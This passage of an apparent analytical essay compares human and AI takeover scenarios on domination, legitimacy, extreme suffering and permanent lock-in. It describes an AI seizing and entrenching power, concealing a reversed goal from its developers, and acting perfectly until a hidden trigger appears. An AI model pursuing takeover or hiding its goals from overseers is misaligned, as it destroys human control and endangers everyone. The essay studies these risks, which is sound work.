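Other philosophers deny that unused power dominates anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Marilyn Friedman's proposal that only actual or attempted interference counts as domination, which avoids calling every strong person or devoted carer a dominator. On that view, a kind dictator might do nothing wrong after taking power. One objection is that women who avoid mistreatment through flattery or ingratiation would then count as undominated. The same would be true of subjects who learned to praise the ruler and keep out of trouble, and the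 regime would look freer than it was.

### Can an AI be a master?

Only an agent can dominate people, so a hurricane can destroy someone's house without dominating them. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents the world. A town council meets this definition, which doesn't require feelings. Any AI able to seize the world and keep it would easily meet it too, so an AI takeover could be a form of servitude as well as a disaster.

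A takeover with no single AI behind it is harder to classify as domination. If people gradually lost control through competition among many systems, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there might be no one agent able to interfere at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle about warehouses where algorithms set workloads and cut the hours of slow workers, who have nobody to appeal to. Most republican philosophers would look for an agent that holds power through the system. Critics such as Dorothea Gädeke think social structures can dominate people without any individual master.

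The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, gives a reason to think human takeover is worse. Kolodny objects mainly to *subordination*, or being set beneath another person as an inferior. On this view, only natural persons can subordinate one another, and it is a kind of category mistake to say that an individual ranks below a collective body. Presumably an individual can't rank below an AI either. People ruled by a dictator would suffer the humiliation of living beneath someone who ought to be their equal, while people ruled by an AI would be subject to what Kolodny calls "alien power". Kolodny accepts that alien power may be objectionable too, but finds subordination more clearly so.

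On Pettit's account, the two outcomes are almost equally bad. Both subject everyone to power that nobody can check, though the ruler in a human takeover may be exempt. This conclusion is fairly secure because it depends only on the takeover being complete, not on anyone's motives. Kolodny's account makes human takeover worse in one respect, but only among people who survive. People killed in an AI takeover would have no superiors, but that would be a perverse reason to prefer it.

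### Who could ever rule legitimately?

Some people object more to how a ruler got power than to the power itself. Neither a coup nor an AI takeover has anyone's consent, so both start out illegitimate. They may differ in whether they could become legitimate later.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a much milder arrangement than a takeover, in which a superintelligent AI has a limited constitutional role and tries to fulfil it. Even this arrangement fails the usual tests of legitimacy. A central bank can be secretive and still be acceptable because its officials answer to legislators and politicians can replace them. These safeguards would all fail at once with an AI far more intelligent than its overseers, because each depends on someone being able to judge the AI's work independently. Better tools for looking inside the AI would help if its reasoning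 were only hidden, but not if people couldn't understand it.

One way around this is to judge authority by whether obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient can sensibly follow a doctor's advice without understanding the treatment if the doctor has a good record. But a superintelligent ruler could influence the measures people used to judge its record.

A human dictator would at least have the kind of reasons that other people can understand and reject. The dictator could also resign and restore elections. Cincinnatus resigned as dictator of Rome after sixteen days in 458 BC, although the Senate had appointed him and no one would have appointed this ruler. Views that put legitimacy first therefore lean towards human takeover as the lesser evil, but only weakly, because few usurpers resign and the decisions of one who relied on superintelligent advice would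 be as hard for others to assess as an AI's.

Since the two outcomes involve nearly equal domination and differ only slightly in legitimacy, most people who value freedom should judge them by the number of deaths, because dead people can't make choices. That again favours human takeover. An exception is one version of Bales's divided galaxy, in which humans keep weapons destructive enough that the AI wouldn't find attacking Earth worth the risk. Humans would lose the rest of the galaxy, but they would have a check on the AI's power over them, which the subjects of even the most generous dictator would lack.

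## Which outcome risks more extreme suffering?

Many people think some lives are worse than death, so counting deaths can miss the worst things a takeover could do. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a study in which most seriously ill hospital patients said that being incontinent, depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. A ruler or an AI with advanced technology could do far worse to people, and keep them alive while it happened.

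An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Suffering could reach that scale because the future could contain so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ of them. If one in a billion of those minds were in agony, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than a million times the number of people alive today. A civilisation could therefore be wonderful for almost everyone in it and still contain more suffering than all of history.

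In worse cases, miserable lives would outnumber happy ones, either for a time or across all of the past and future. Sotala and Gloor think a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept a miserable period if it made a much larger happy one possible. But nobody who gives any weight to suffering would want a future in which misery permanently outweighed happiness.

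Extreme suffering could be a by-product, for example if an AI found that workers who feel pain do better work. Someone could inflict it on purpose, out of sadism or because they thought the victims deserved it. Or it could come from conflict, if one side tortured minds to extort something from another side that cared about them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* also includes suffering that arises naturally, which a human or AI ruler might fail to prevent.

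### How much should suffering count?

Classical utilitarians think 10²⁰ miserable lives are exactly as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. People with suffering-focused views reject this symmetry, for reasons that Sotala and Gloor set out. Many of us would help a million people in pain rather than create ten million new happy people. Someone who exists and suffers is badly off, while nobody is worse off for never having been born.

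Some suffering also seems too terrible for anything to make up for it. Many people doubt that any number of good parties could justify one person's torture. On a more radical view, with roots in Buddhism and Epicureanism, happiness is just the absence of suffering. Pleasure is then good only because it relieves our cravings, and someone who is perfectly content without it lacks nothing.

Each of these ideas has awkward consequences. If creating happy people is neutral, it is hard to explain why creating someone with a wonderful life is better than creating someone with a decent one. Sotala and Gloor quote Hilary Greaves on the difficulty of turning this kind of neutrality into an acceptable theory. If nothing can make up for torture, a galaxy full of flourishing civilisations in which one person was tortured for an hour would be worse than an empty galaxy. And if pleasure only relieves cravings,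 it is hard to explain pleasant surprises, such as a beautiful view that nobody was longing for.

A strict suffering-focused view may also imply that a painless end to the world would be good. In an interview summarised by Qureshi and Wiblin, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discusses negative utilitarianism, which puts reducing suffering above everything else, as one of the main sources of arguments for this conclusion. He still thinks we should believe that extinction would be very bad.

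You can reject the absolute versions and still think that agony matters much more than joy. Let *w* be the number of supremely happy lives needed to make up for one life of the worst agony. A classical utilitarian sets *w* at 1, and someone who thinks nothing could make up for it sets *w* at infinity. Most people would probably choose something in between, though any particular number is hard to defend.

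### Rulers who want others to suffer

Davidson expects usurpers to have the dark triad traits. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) adds a fourth trait, sadism, which matters most here because a sadist enjoys hurting people even when there is nothing to gain.

Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had this trait. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had a film made of the execution of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 and, according to his minister Albert Speer, had it shown again and again. Althaus and Baumann also point to leaders of fairly autocratic states who did much less harm, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, as a sign that character matters.

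They admit that this evidence has the usual problem with profiles of dictators, which is that people infer a leader's character from his actions. Political instability and extremist ideologies may also explain atrocities better than one man's personality. But these doubts are mainly about how much harm sadists caused in the past, when they depended on other people, so the doubts matter less for a ruler whose machines will obey any order.

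Death limited the suffering Stalin could inflict, since his victims died and eventually he did too. If minds could be copied onto computers, a ruler with obedient superintelligence could keep victims alive indefinitely, create more of them, and live just as long. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with this technology and point out that nobody would be left to restrain them.

Still, a sadist probably wants to watch, so a few thousand victims might be enough. That would be horrific, but not an s-risk. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* describes fanatics as perhaps even more worrying, because they may think it is morally good to torture wrongdoers and may count everyone who doesn't share their beliefs as a wrongdoer. A ruler who believes this has a reason to punish all of them, whether or not anyone is watching.

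### What fanatics might do with obedient AI

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and are willing to use any means. By its count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Fanatics were responsible for about 174 million deaths from mass violence in that period, or 69 percent of the total.

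One commenter on the post objected that the Mongols killed on an enormous scale without much ideology, because they wanted an empire and had a superior way of fighting. Ideology may often just provide an excuse for wars that would have happened anyway. This is a reasonable objection about deaths, but it has less force for extreme suffering because, as someone replied, a ruler who only wants to conquer has no reason to make people suffer forever.

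*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers a more direct clue from a survey about eternal punishment. The researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. They asked whether people wanted a hell to be created, and counted only those who agreed and who also answered "forever" and at least "1%" on separate questions about extreme punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent met this standard, compared with 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People who wanted a hell also tended to score somewhat higher on sadism (a correlation of 0.25) and on several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

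These numbers are alarming, but they are probably much too high as estimates of what people would do. Online respondents often click through questions quickly, the samples did not represent their countries, and many people contradicted themselves. It is also easy to agree with an abstract statement about hell, and someone who had to give the order and could see what followed might feel very differently.

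Religious belief alone doesn't explain the answers either, since China, where most people are atheist or agnostic by the survey's classification, was in the higher group. According to the post, no known serious theologian has proposed building a hell, and both Christianity and Islam reserve that judgement for God. The post's greater concern is believers who misread their scriptures and want to make them come true. An AI desperate to please a ruler with such beliefs might even do this without being asked, by building the heaven and hell the ruler expected to find.

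Fanatics may never gain total control, because they reject evidence, drive away talented people and struggle to form alliances, and because most of the leading AI companies are in the United States. But if they permanently controlled even 1 percent of the reachable universe, they could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

A ruler who isn't cruel could also allow others to be cruel. Sotala and Gloor consider an AI that gives every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. They think somebody would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. A usurper who rewarded loyal followers this way would take a similar risk with a smaller group, whose members might be worse than average.

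### Suffering that nobody wants

An AI that took over would probably have no interest in taking revenge or creating a hell, though one that learned from human writing might have picked up some spite. Sotala and Gloor worry more about indifference. Pain seems to have evolved because it controls behaviour well. An AI that needed billions of workers might build them to feel pain for the same reason, and wouldn't care if they suffered.

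These workers might also have little happiness to offset their suffering. Sotala and Gloor draw on psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions cause specific reactions, such as running away, while joy encourages play and exploration that build skills and friendships. An AI whose workers only had to do one job and stay under control might have a use for fear but not for joy.

Tomasik suggests in a 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that AI workers might also need some sense of effort, so that they don't waste resources on hopeless tasks. But a machine could track effort without finding it unpleasant, as a car's gauge measures fuel. Rohin Shah's doubt about whether training gives AI systems any feelings applies here too. The simpler the processes that can suffer, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create huge numbers of them by accident.

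An AI might also simulate conscious beings to learn how people behave, or rerun the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common aliens are. Rerunning evolution would repeat hundreds of millions of years of animals starving and eating one another, and the AI might do it many times.

A human ruler could cause all of this as well. An AI that served someone who cared only about humans would have no more reason to spare its workers or the animals in its simulations than an indifferent AI would. Humanity's record with animals is discouraging, since people slaughtered about 68 billion of them for food in 2012, many after lives in factory farms. However, Sotala and Gloor also mention an argument that people are "not evil, just lazy", and keep animals this way because it is cheap. A ruler with superintelligent help could presumably get meat, workers and scientific knowledge without suffering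 just by asking, and this would take only slightly more resources. An indifferent AI wouldn't use any extra resources to prevent suffering.

Sotala and Gloor argue that a compassionate AI with no rivals could prevent almost any suffering, including any that competition might cause if anxious or unhappy minds proved the most productive. An AI that seized power for its own goals would also end competition, and if it killed everyone, it would end human cruelty too. But it would have no reason to prevent suffering that served those goals.

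Takeovers also remove a possible safeguard. Carl Shulman, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, considered civilisations that build machines to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible from each unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take equal energy to produce, even slightly benevolent civilisations would probably create more pleasure than suffering. But a single ruler without compassion could stop anyone from creating that pleasure.

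It is harder to tell which outcome risks more suffering from conflict. A complete takeover leaves no rivals on Earth to extort, while an incomplete one might leave several powerful AI systems or states able to threaten one another. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to be more willing than others to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, and they warn that AI systems could inherit these tendencies. An AI with alien goals might make threats just as readily if it expected them to work.

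Human takeover looks better than AI takeover if we consider only suffering that is a by-product of other goals, because most people have at least some sympathy for others and the ruler could act on it without giving up much. But it looks worse when we consider deliberate cruelty, and this may matter more, because someone who is trying to cause pain will probably cause much more of it with the same resources than an AI that causes it by accident.

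### Would an AI with almost human values be worse?

Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI with almost human values could cause more suffering than one with completely alien values. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has little reason to create anything like a person. As an AI's goals get closer to ours, it becomes more likely to fill the universe with minds like ours, and if it is wrong about what makes life good, those minds could have terrible lives. Tomasik calls this a *near miss*.

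In his most extreme example, an AI contains a perfect description, V, of everything humans value. An error then flips the sign, so the AI maximises −V. A more accurate description makes the result worse, because the AI can work out exactly what we would hate most. In a milder example, people ask an AI for as many happy creatures as possible, but it gets the design of a happy mind slightly wrong and fills the universe with beings who have severe depression or anxiety. They would suffer much less intensely than the victims in the first example, because the AI isn't trying to hurt them.

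People make similar mistakes. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer meant to write that a fraudulent email was illegitimate, but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A gibberish reply would have done no harm. Tomasik also describes Buddhists who buy captive birds to release them. Hunters then trap more birds to sell, sometimes recapturing the released ones. If the buyers hadn't cared about animals, nobody would have trapped those birds.

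Tomasik uses a simple calculation to weigh the risk that an AI meant to minimise suffering has the sign of its goal flipped and maximises suffering instead. Let M be the most suffering that anyone could create, and suppose the future will contain a millionth of M by default. An AI that succeeds in minimising suffering can prevent at most M/1,000,000. If the sign flips, it creates M. If the chance of a flip is greater than about one in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop caring about suffering.

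The calculation assumes an AI with an explicit goal that a single error could reverse. Current AI systems don't have their values written down in one place. Their developers use scores in training, and a mistake in those scores could reward the opposite of what the developers want, but a model that became as bad as possible would usually be easy to spot. A reversal would be dangerous only if it happened late, or if the AI was capable enough to hide it. Tomasik hopes the example is unrealistic.

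Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed never giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that no error could make it pursue the opposite of those values. This would be difficult with language models, which learn much about what people love and fear from their training text. But learning what people fear is different from aiming to cause it, and a paperclip maximiser might learn just as much while aiming only to make paperclips.

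The milder example depends less on one unlikely error, but it assumes that the AI loses a value that guards against suffering. Losing boredom, as in Yudkowsky's example, might only make an otherwise good future dull. An AI that kept our wish for large populations but lost our concern for pain might cause suffering on a large scale. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from history might give too much weight to ideas like that.

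On the other hand, Tomasik notes that an AI that had learned most of our values might also have learned our horror of torture, and so might avoid creating the worst kinds of agony. An AI with alien goals could simulate people being tortured whenever this served its goals. He doesn't think such near misses are clearly worse overall. It seems likely that most are better than an alien AI, but that a few are so much worse that they could make near misses worse on average.

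A human usurper can be a kind of near miss too. A narcissist or a fanatic shares most of our values but lacks some important ones or has added a terrible one. Tomasik thinks our shared biology makes the very worst outcomes less likely under human rulers, because few people could want as much suffering as is physically possible. But he notes that many people have long believed that eternal torture is just. The near-miss argument therefore counts against some human rulers as well as some AIs, so it gives no general reason to prefer either kind of takeover.

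The argument also suggests that the danger does not fall steadily as alignment improves. Near misses would be very rare if nobody tried to align AI with human values and would never happen if everyone succeeded perfectly, so the risk must be highest somewhere in between. Nobody knows which side of that peak we are on. Tomasik's curve covers only suffering from near misses, though, and a misaligned AI could cause other kinds at any point along it.

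### How likely does cruelty have to be?

Some invented numbers show how rare cruel rulers would have to be for human takeover to remain the better outcome. Suppose that a human ruler creates a future worth 0.3 unless they are cruel, and that a cruel ruler creates one worth −100. An AI takeover has a 0.1 percent chance of being worth −100 and is otherwise worth 0. The 0.1 percent could come from a 10 percent chance that the AI is a near miss and a 1 percent chance that a near miss goes this badly. If the ruler has a probability *c* of being cruel, the expected values are:

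Human takeover: 0.3 × (1 − c) − 100c = 0.3 − 100.3c

AI takeover: 0.001 × (−100) = −0.1

They are equal when c = 0.4/100.3, or about 0.4 percent. If more than about one usurper in 250 would be cruel in this way, human takeover is worse, even though it is much better in almost every case.

A future worth −100 is extraordinarily bad. By the definition of the scale, a 1 percent chance of it is enough to cancel a 99 percent chance of the best possible future. A classical utilitarian might not think any future could be that bad. If joy and agony take the same resources to produce, a universe devoted entirely to agony is worth about −1 to someone who treats them symmetrically, and −*w* to someone who gives agony a weight of *w*. Write *a* for the chance that an AI takeover leads to such a universe. The break-even chance of cruelty is then

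c = (0.3 + aw) / (0.3 + w).

| Weight given to agony (*w*) | Break-even if *a* is 0.1% | Break-even if *a* is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 23% | 24% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 1.03% |

With equal weights, human takeover is better unless nearly a quarter of usurpers would devote the universe to torture, which is hard to believe. As the weight on suffering rises, the break-even point falls towards *a*, the AI's chance of doing the same, but never below it. Someone who cares only about preventing extreme suffering can ignore the 0.3 and ask which takeover is more likely to cause it.

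The numbers also depend on a cruel ruler using everything for cruelty, and few people are that single-minded. Suppose that a fanatic uses 1 percent of all resources to create a hell and the rest as an ordinary ruler would. At a weight of 100, this future is worth 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.7. The break-even point then rises from 0.4 percent to about 40 percent. Even for someone who cares only about agony, it would be 10 percent, because the AI's near miss uses a hundred times as many resources for torture as the fanatic does. An AI that maximised the wrong thing would have no other use for its resources.

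Suffering as a by-product also changes the result. If the original example includes a 5 percent chance that the AI creates workers in enough pain to make the future worth −10, the value of AI takeover falls to −0.6, and the break-even point for an entirely cruel ruler rises to about 0.9 percent. If human rulers often did the same to their own workers, the break-even point would fall again.

### What would narrow the range?

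Few people have published numerical estimates on this question. Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik sees a 52 percent chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering. Vinding also thinks it is unclear which is worse, and considers preventing horrific outcomes of both kinds about equally urgent.

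Tomasik's 52 percent is about human control in general, which includes elected governments. People who seize power are probably crueller than average, so anyone who accepts his figure should be less than 52 percent confident that a human takeover would lead to less suffering than an AI takeover, and their confidence could easily fall below half.

Using the survey on eternal punishment to make even a rough estimate for usurpers requires guessing. If 11 percent of usurpers wanted a hell and one in 25 of those built one, the chance of a usurper building a hell would be 0.44 percent. That is just above the break-even point in the first example, but far below the break-even point for a hell that took up only 1 percent of the universe. For someone who gives agony a weight of 100, the ranking depends more on how much of the universe a cruel ruler would devote to cruelty than on small changes in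 how common such rulers are.

History could help with both. Researchers could look at how often dictators tortured people after it had stopped being useful, and how much they were willing to give up to do it. Raters could assess writings and reports from before the leaders took power, with the names removed, to avoid judging them by what they later did. Althaus and Baumann also want tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat, perhaps based on what former colleagues say, because a clever sadist would lie on a questionnaire. Such tests would be most useful when applied to the few people who could seize power with AI.

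Researchers could study near misses by deliberately introducing small errors into the goals they train models on and counting how often the models become cruel rather than merely useless. Results from small models might not apply to much more capable ones, but they would be better than a guess of 1 percent.

As with happy AI lives, research on consciousness could change the estimates for both takeovers. If only biological brains can suffer, a cruel ruler could not multiply suffering by filling computers with copies of their victims, and an indifferent AI's digital workers would feel nothing. The ruler or the AI could still breed living victims, but this would be slower and take more resources, and an AI would rarely do it by accident.

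## Would a ruler's values be permanent, or could they improve?

Dictators have always died or lost power eventually. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953, and Khrushchev denounced him three years later. A cruel ruler with advanced AI would be far more dangerous than Stalin if nobody ever succeeded them, though the danger would be somewhat smaller if they might become kinder after a few centuries.

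Permanence matters just as much when comparing human takeover with AI takeover. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues against the view that, apart from extinction, the effects of what we do now will fade over time. As Barnett pointed out, there would still be a civilisation after an AI takeover. Someone who thinks nobody can predictably affect how good a civilisation becomes therefore has no long-term reason to prevent AI takeover. Anyone who fears AI takeover because of its effects on the distant future already believes that one event this century could permanently change how good that future is, and a human takeover might be such an event too.

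### How AI could keep a regime going

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a regime could pursue the same goals for millions of years. It assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but it does not assume superintelligence. Suppose the president who cancelled the election now wants to decide how the world runs for ever.

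The president first needs a detailed record of what they want. Written laws aren't detailed enough, because circumstances change. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral problems that new technologies create. But the president could preserve a whole mind. This could be a working copy of their own brain on a computer, if that becomes possible, or an AI that has spent years asking them about difficult cases. Centuries later, the regime could start up the stored mind and ask it what to do.

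Computers then have to preserve this record without errors. The simplest method is to keep several copies and go with the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

With five copies, the chance that the majority is wrong falls to about one in 100,000, and with eleven it falls to about one in two billion. Modern error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with much less extra storage. This reliability depends on errors being independent, so the regime would also have to keep the copies far enough apart that a single accident, such as a meteor strike, could not destroy them all. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy the record.

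The regime also needs officials and soldiers who keep following the record. AI systems could do these jobs, but they would have to continue learning about the world, which might change what they want, as it does with people. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest restarting the original stored mind whenever an important or unfamiliar question comes up, because its values would have had no time to change. The regime could start many copies, give each the facts in a different order and check that they agreed. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

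For everyday work, the regime could keep resetting its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested version. Systems that needed long experience could work under supervisors that knew less but could stop them from doing anything disastrous. If some argument kept turning loyal systems into doubters, the regime could train simple AIs to recognise the argument and keep everyone away from it. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress.

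Testing has the same weakness here as in audits for secret loyalties, because an AI could behave perfectly until it met a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To catch this, the regime would need to read the AI's goals from its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to give up a lot for it could eventually develop AI transparent enough for this. This is one of the weaker steps in their argument.

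Finally, the regime has to deal with its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues consider having an AI loyal to the regime watch each person. In 2022, renting computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. Watching eight billion people would have cost some $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell 100-fold and AI made the economy ten times larger, watching everyone all the time would take less than 1 percent of output.

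A regime probably wouldn't need to watch people this closely. It would only need to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or escaping to parts of space it didn't control.

### How long could it last?

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up economic growth and new technology to do so. An AI civilisation with its own nuclear power could survive volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts that might starve people by darkening the sky. The regime would have to leave Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable to last much longer than a billion years. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it didn't meet aliens, and they say this possibility should be given a probability of at least 20 percent.

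These are claims about what is possible, and they depend on two large conditions. The regime must already dominate the world militarily and economically, and someone must know how to align AI. Alignment would be easier for the regime than for AI companies, because a regime with no competitors could use human-level AI and spend decades checking it. But if nobody solves alignment in time, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

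Lasting a million years would be very hard for a regime. One with a 1 percent chance of falling each year would last about a century on average. To have an even chance of surviving for a million years, it would have to keep the yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million.

It wouldn't need to be that secure from the start, though. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years and uses them to make sure of the next twenty, then uses those to make sure of the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has a 10 percent chance of falling in the first period and that this chance halves each time, even though each period is twice as long as the last. The chance that it never falls is

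0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, the government would have about a one in six chance of surviving the first seventeen periods, or 1.3 million years, and it would certainly fall eventually. So its first few decades matter a great deal, because people can still remove it then and it can still make mistakes.

### Why MacAskill avoids the term "lock-in"

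*Lock-in* usually means a state in which some values or rulers remain dominant for a very long time and cannot realistically be removed. MacAskill thinks the idea that nobody can change anything is misleading. An immortal dictator could have a change of heart at any time and free everyone, but the worry is that this never happens.

Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either. A society might change constantly but still be stuck in an endless cycle of booms and busts. An event can also have lasting effects without keeping society in one state. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country had won could still affect how good the distant future was.

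MacAskill therefore prefers the concept of *persistent path-dependence*. An event's effects qualify if they could easily have been different, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. By this standard, a global dictatorship would matter even if it had a fair chance of ending. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

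He lists several ways this could happen besides AI institutions. People might stop ageing, or copy their minds onto computers. He imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that copies of a selfish person could come into conflict, because each would want its own happiness. A government of Stalin's copies might therefore not be very stable.

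A ruler could also design their subjects. Most minds in the future will probably be AIs whose preferences somebody chose, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks the people in a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, so the ruler wouldn't need to spy on them. He also expects people to become able to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot might choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence, or a party loyalist might choose never to doubt the party.

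Space settlement could make an early advantage permanent. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever reaches it first could keep it indefinitely. Launching small probes towards every star in the Milky Way, and towards other galaxies, might take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output, so settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress. A revolution on Earth might come too late, because the ruler's machines would already hold everywhere else.

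### Which ways out would remain?

Finnveden and colleagues don't discuss whether a misaligned AI could make its own rule permanent after a takeover, but it could use most of the same methods. The two kinds of ruler differ more in how their rule might end:

| Way out | Under a human ruler | Under an AI ruler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Open until the ruler can stop ageing or copy their mind | Closed, because software doesn't age |
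| Succession | Open unless the ruler leaves power to a copy or a designed heir | Open only if the AI builds successors that it can't align |
| Change of mind | Open unless the ruler deliberately prevents it | Open if learning can change the AI's goals |
| Revolt by the population | Nearly closed once machines do the army's work | Nearly closed |
| Revolt by the machines | Open if the AI isn't really loyal | Open if copies of the AI come to disagree |
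| Handing power back | Open, but rulers rarely do it | Open only if people survive and the AI wants to |

Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that ending ageing would have kept the average dictator in power for only four more years, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons before they die of old age. A loyal AI army would remove many of those reasons. A future dictator's subjects would therefore depend far more on death to end the dictator's rule than subjects did in the past, and a cure for ageing would prolong that rule by much more.

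Succession has often changed a regime's goals. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, considers it by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China. A ruler with AI could leave power to a stored copy of their own mind, but they might also want it to pass to their children, whose values may differ from their own.

An AI ruler would also have a succession problem. If it took over because humans didn't know how to align AI, it might not know how to make a smarter successor share its goals either. It could avoid the problem by making exact copies of itself and never improving them, but they would be less capable than a improved successor. Unlike Stalin, an AI could also have goals that aren't about itself, which would give its copies less to fight about.

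If a human ruler's AIs revolted, the human takeover would become an AI takeover. Nothing similar would push an AI-run world back towards human rule. In the long run, human rule may therefore be less stable than AI rule, without its subjects having much better prospects.

Even so, a human takeover leaves more ways to restore freedom, mainly because a person could relent. Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 0.4, as before, and permanent rule by a mediocre human is worth 0.10. If the ruler has a 20 percent chance of restoring free government early on, the value of the takeover rises to 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 0.16. The chance of relenting would matter much less if it came only after the ruler had settled the galaxy. The probes MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, so the ruler could tell distant colonies about a change of heart, but the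 colonies would need orders to listen.

Even a decent ruler might do great harm by trying to make good values permanent instead of continuing to question them. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill warned that permanently fixing today's best guesses could build in errors that we can't yet see. Bentham's Bulldog, in a 2026 podcast from Forethought, argues that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale.

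### Could one person find the right values?

*Moral convergence* is the possible tendency of people or AIs who reflect well to arrive at the same moral view. If it were strong enough, even a global dictatorship could have a good chance of reaching a great future, because the dictator would work out what was truly valuable, come to want it and use the whole world's resources to get it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill say they don't believe this, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts did.

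Almost everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but this agreement is a weak argument for convergence. These things are useful for nearly any purpose, so people who agree on them might still want different things once they had plenty of all three. One person might want the endless bliss that some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome, and another might find it worthless.

People's values may also be close together now only because people have done very little moral reflection so far, just as two walkers who set off from the same place are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. A footnote in *Better Futures* models this by having each person's views wander at random from a shared starting point. The average distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection takes them ten times as far apart. In this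 model, a ruler who thinks for a million years ends up, on average, further from everyone else's values than one who barely thinks.

The model assumes that nothing pulls people towards better views. Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery in most countries and the growth of women's rights, might suggest that something does, but we judge this progress by modern values, so it isn't surprising that history seems to have moved towards them. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now see a move towards more authoritarian values as progress. MacAskill also mentions a study by Jackson and Medvedev, whose methods he hasn't checked, which found that views on questions such as divorce and homosexuality have diverged between Western countries and the rest of the world over the last 40 years.

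Much of the progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens can't do this, and that digital minds might not either if somebody designed them never to complain. People couldn't do it effectively under a dictator with a loyal army either. The dictator would never have to justify anything to an opponent or even meet one. A commenter on *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* suspected that the mechanisms behind moral progress would probably disappear even if power didn't become so concentrated. If so, the problem comes partly from advanced AI in general, and dictatorship makes it worse.

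One advantage of a dictatorship is that only one person has to change their mind. For a democracy to reach a great future through convergence, most powerful people would have to reach the right view and care enough to act on it. But relying on one person also makes a dictatorship riskier, because if the ruler gets it wrong, nobody elsewhere can do better.

### Would better advice or great wealth help?

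A ruler with superintelligent advisers could commission billions of simulated inquiries into ethics, some equivalent to millions of years of thought. This should eliminate factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning. But politicians today choose advisers who already share their outlook, and more often ask them how to achieve an aim than whether it is good. A ruler could easily do the same with AI.

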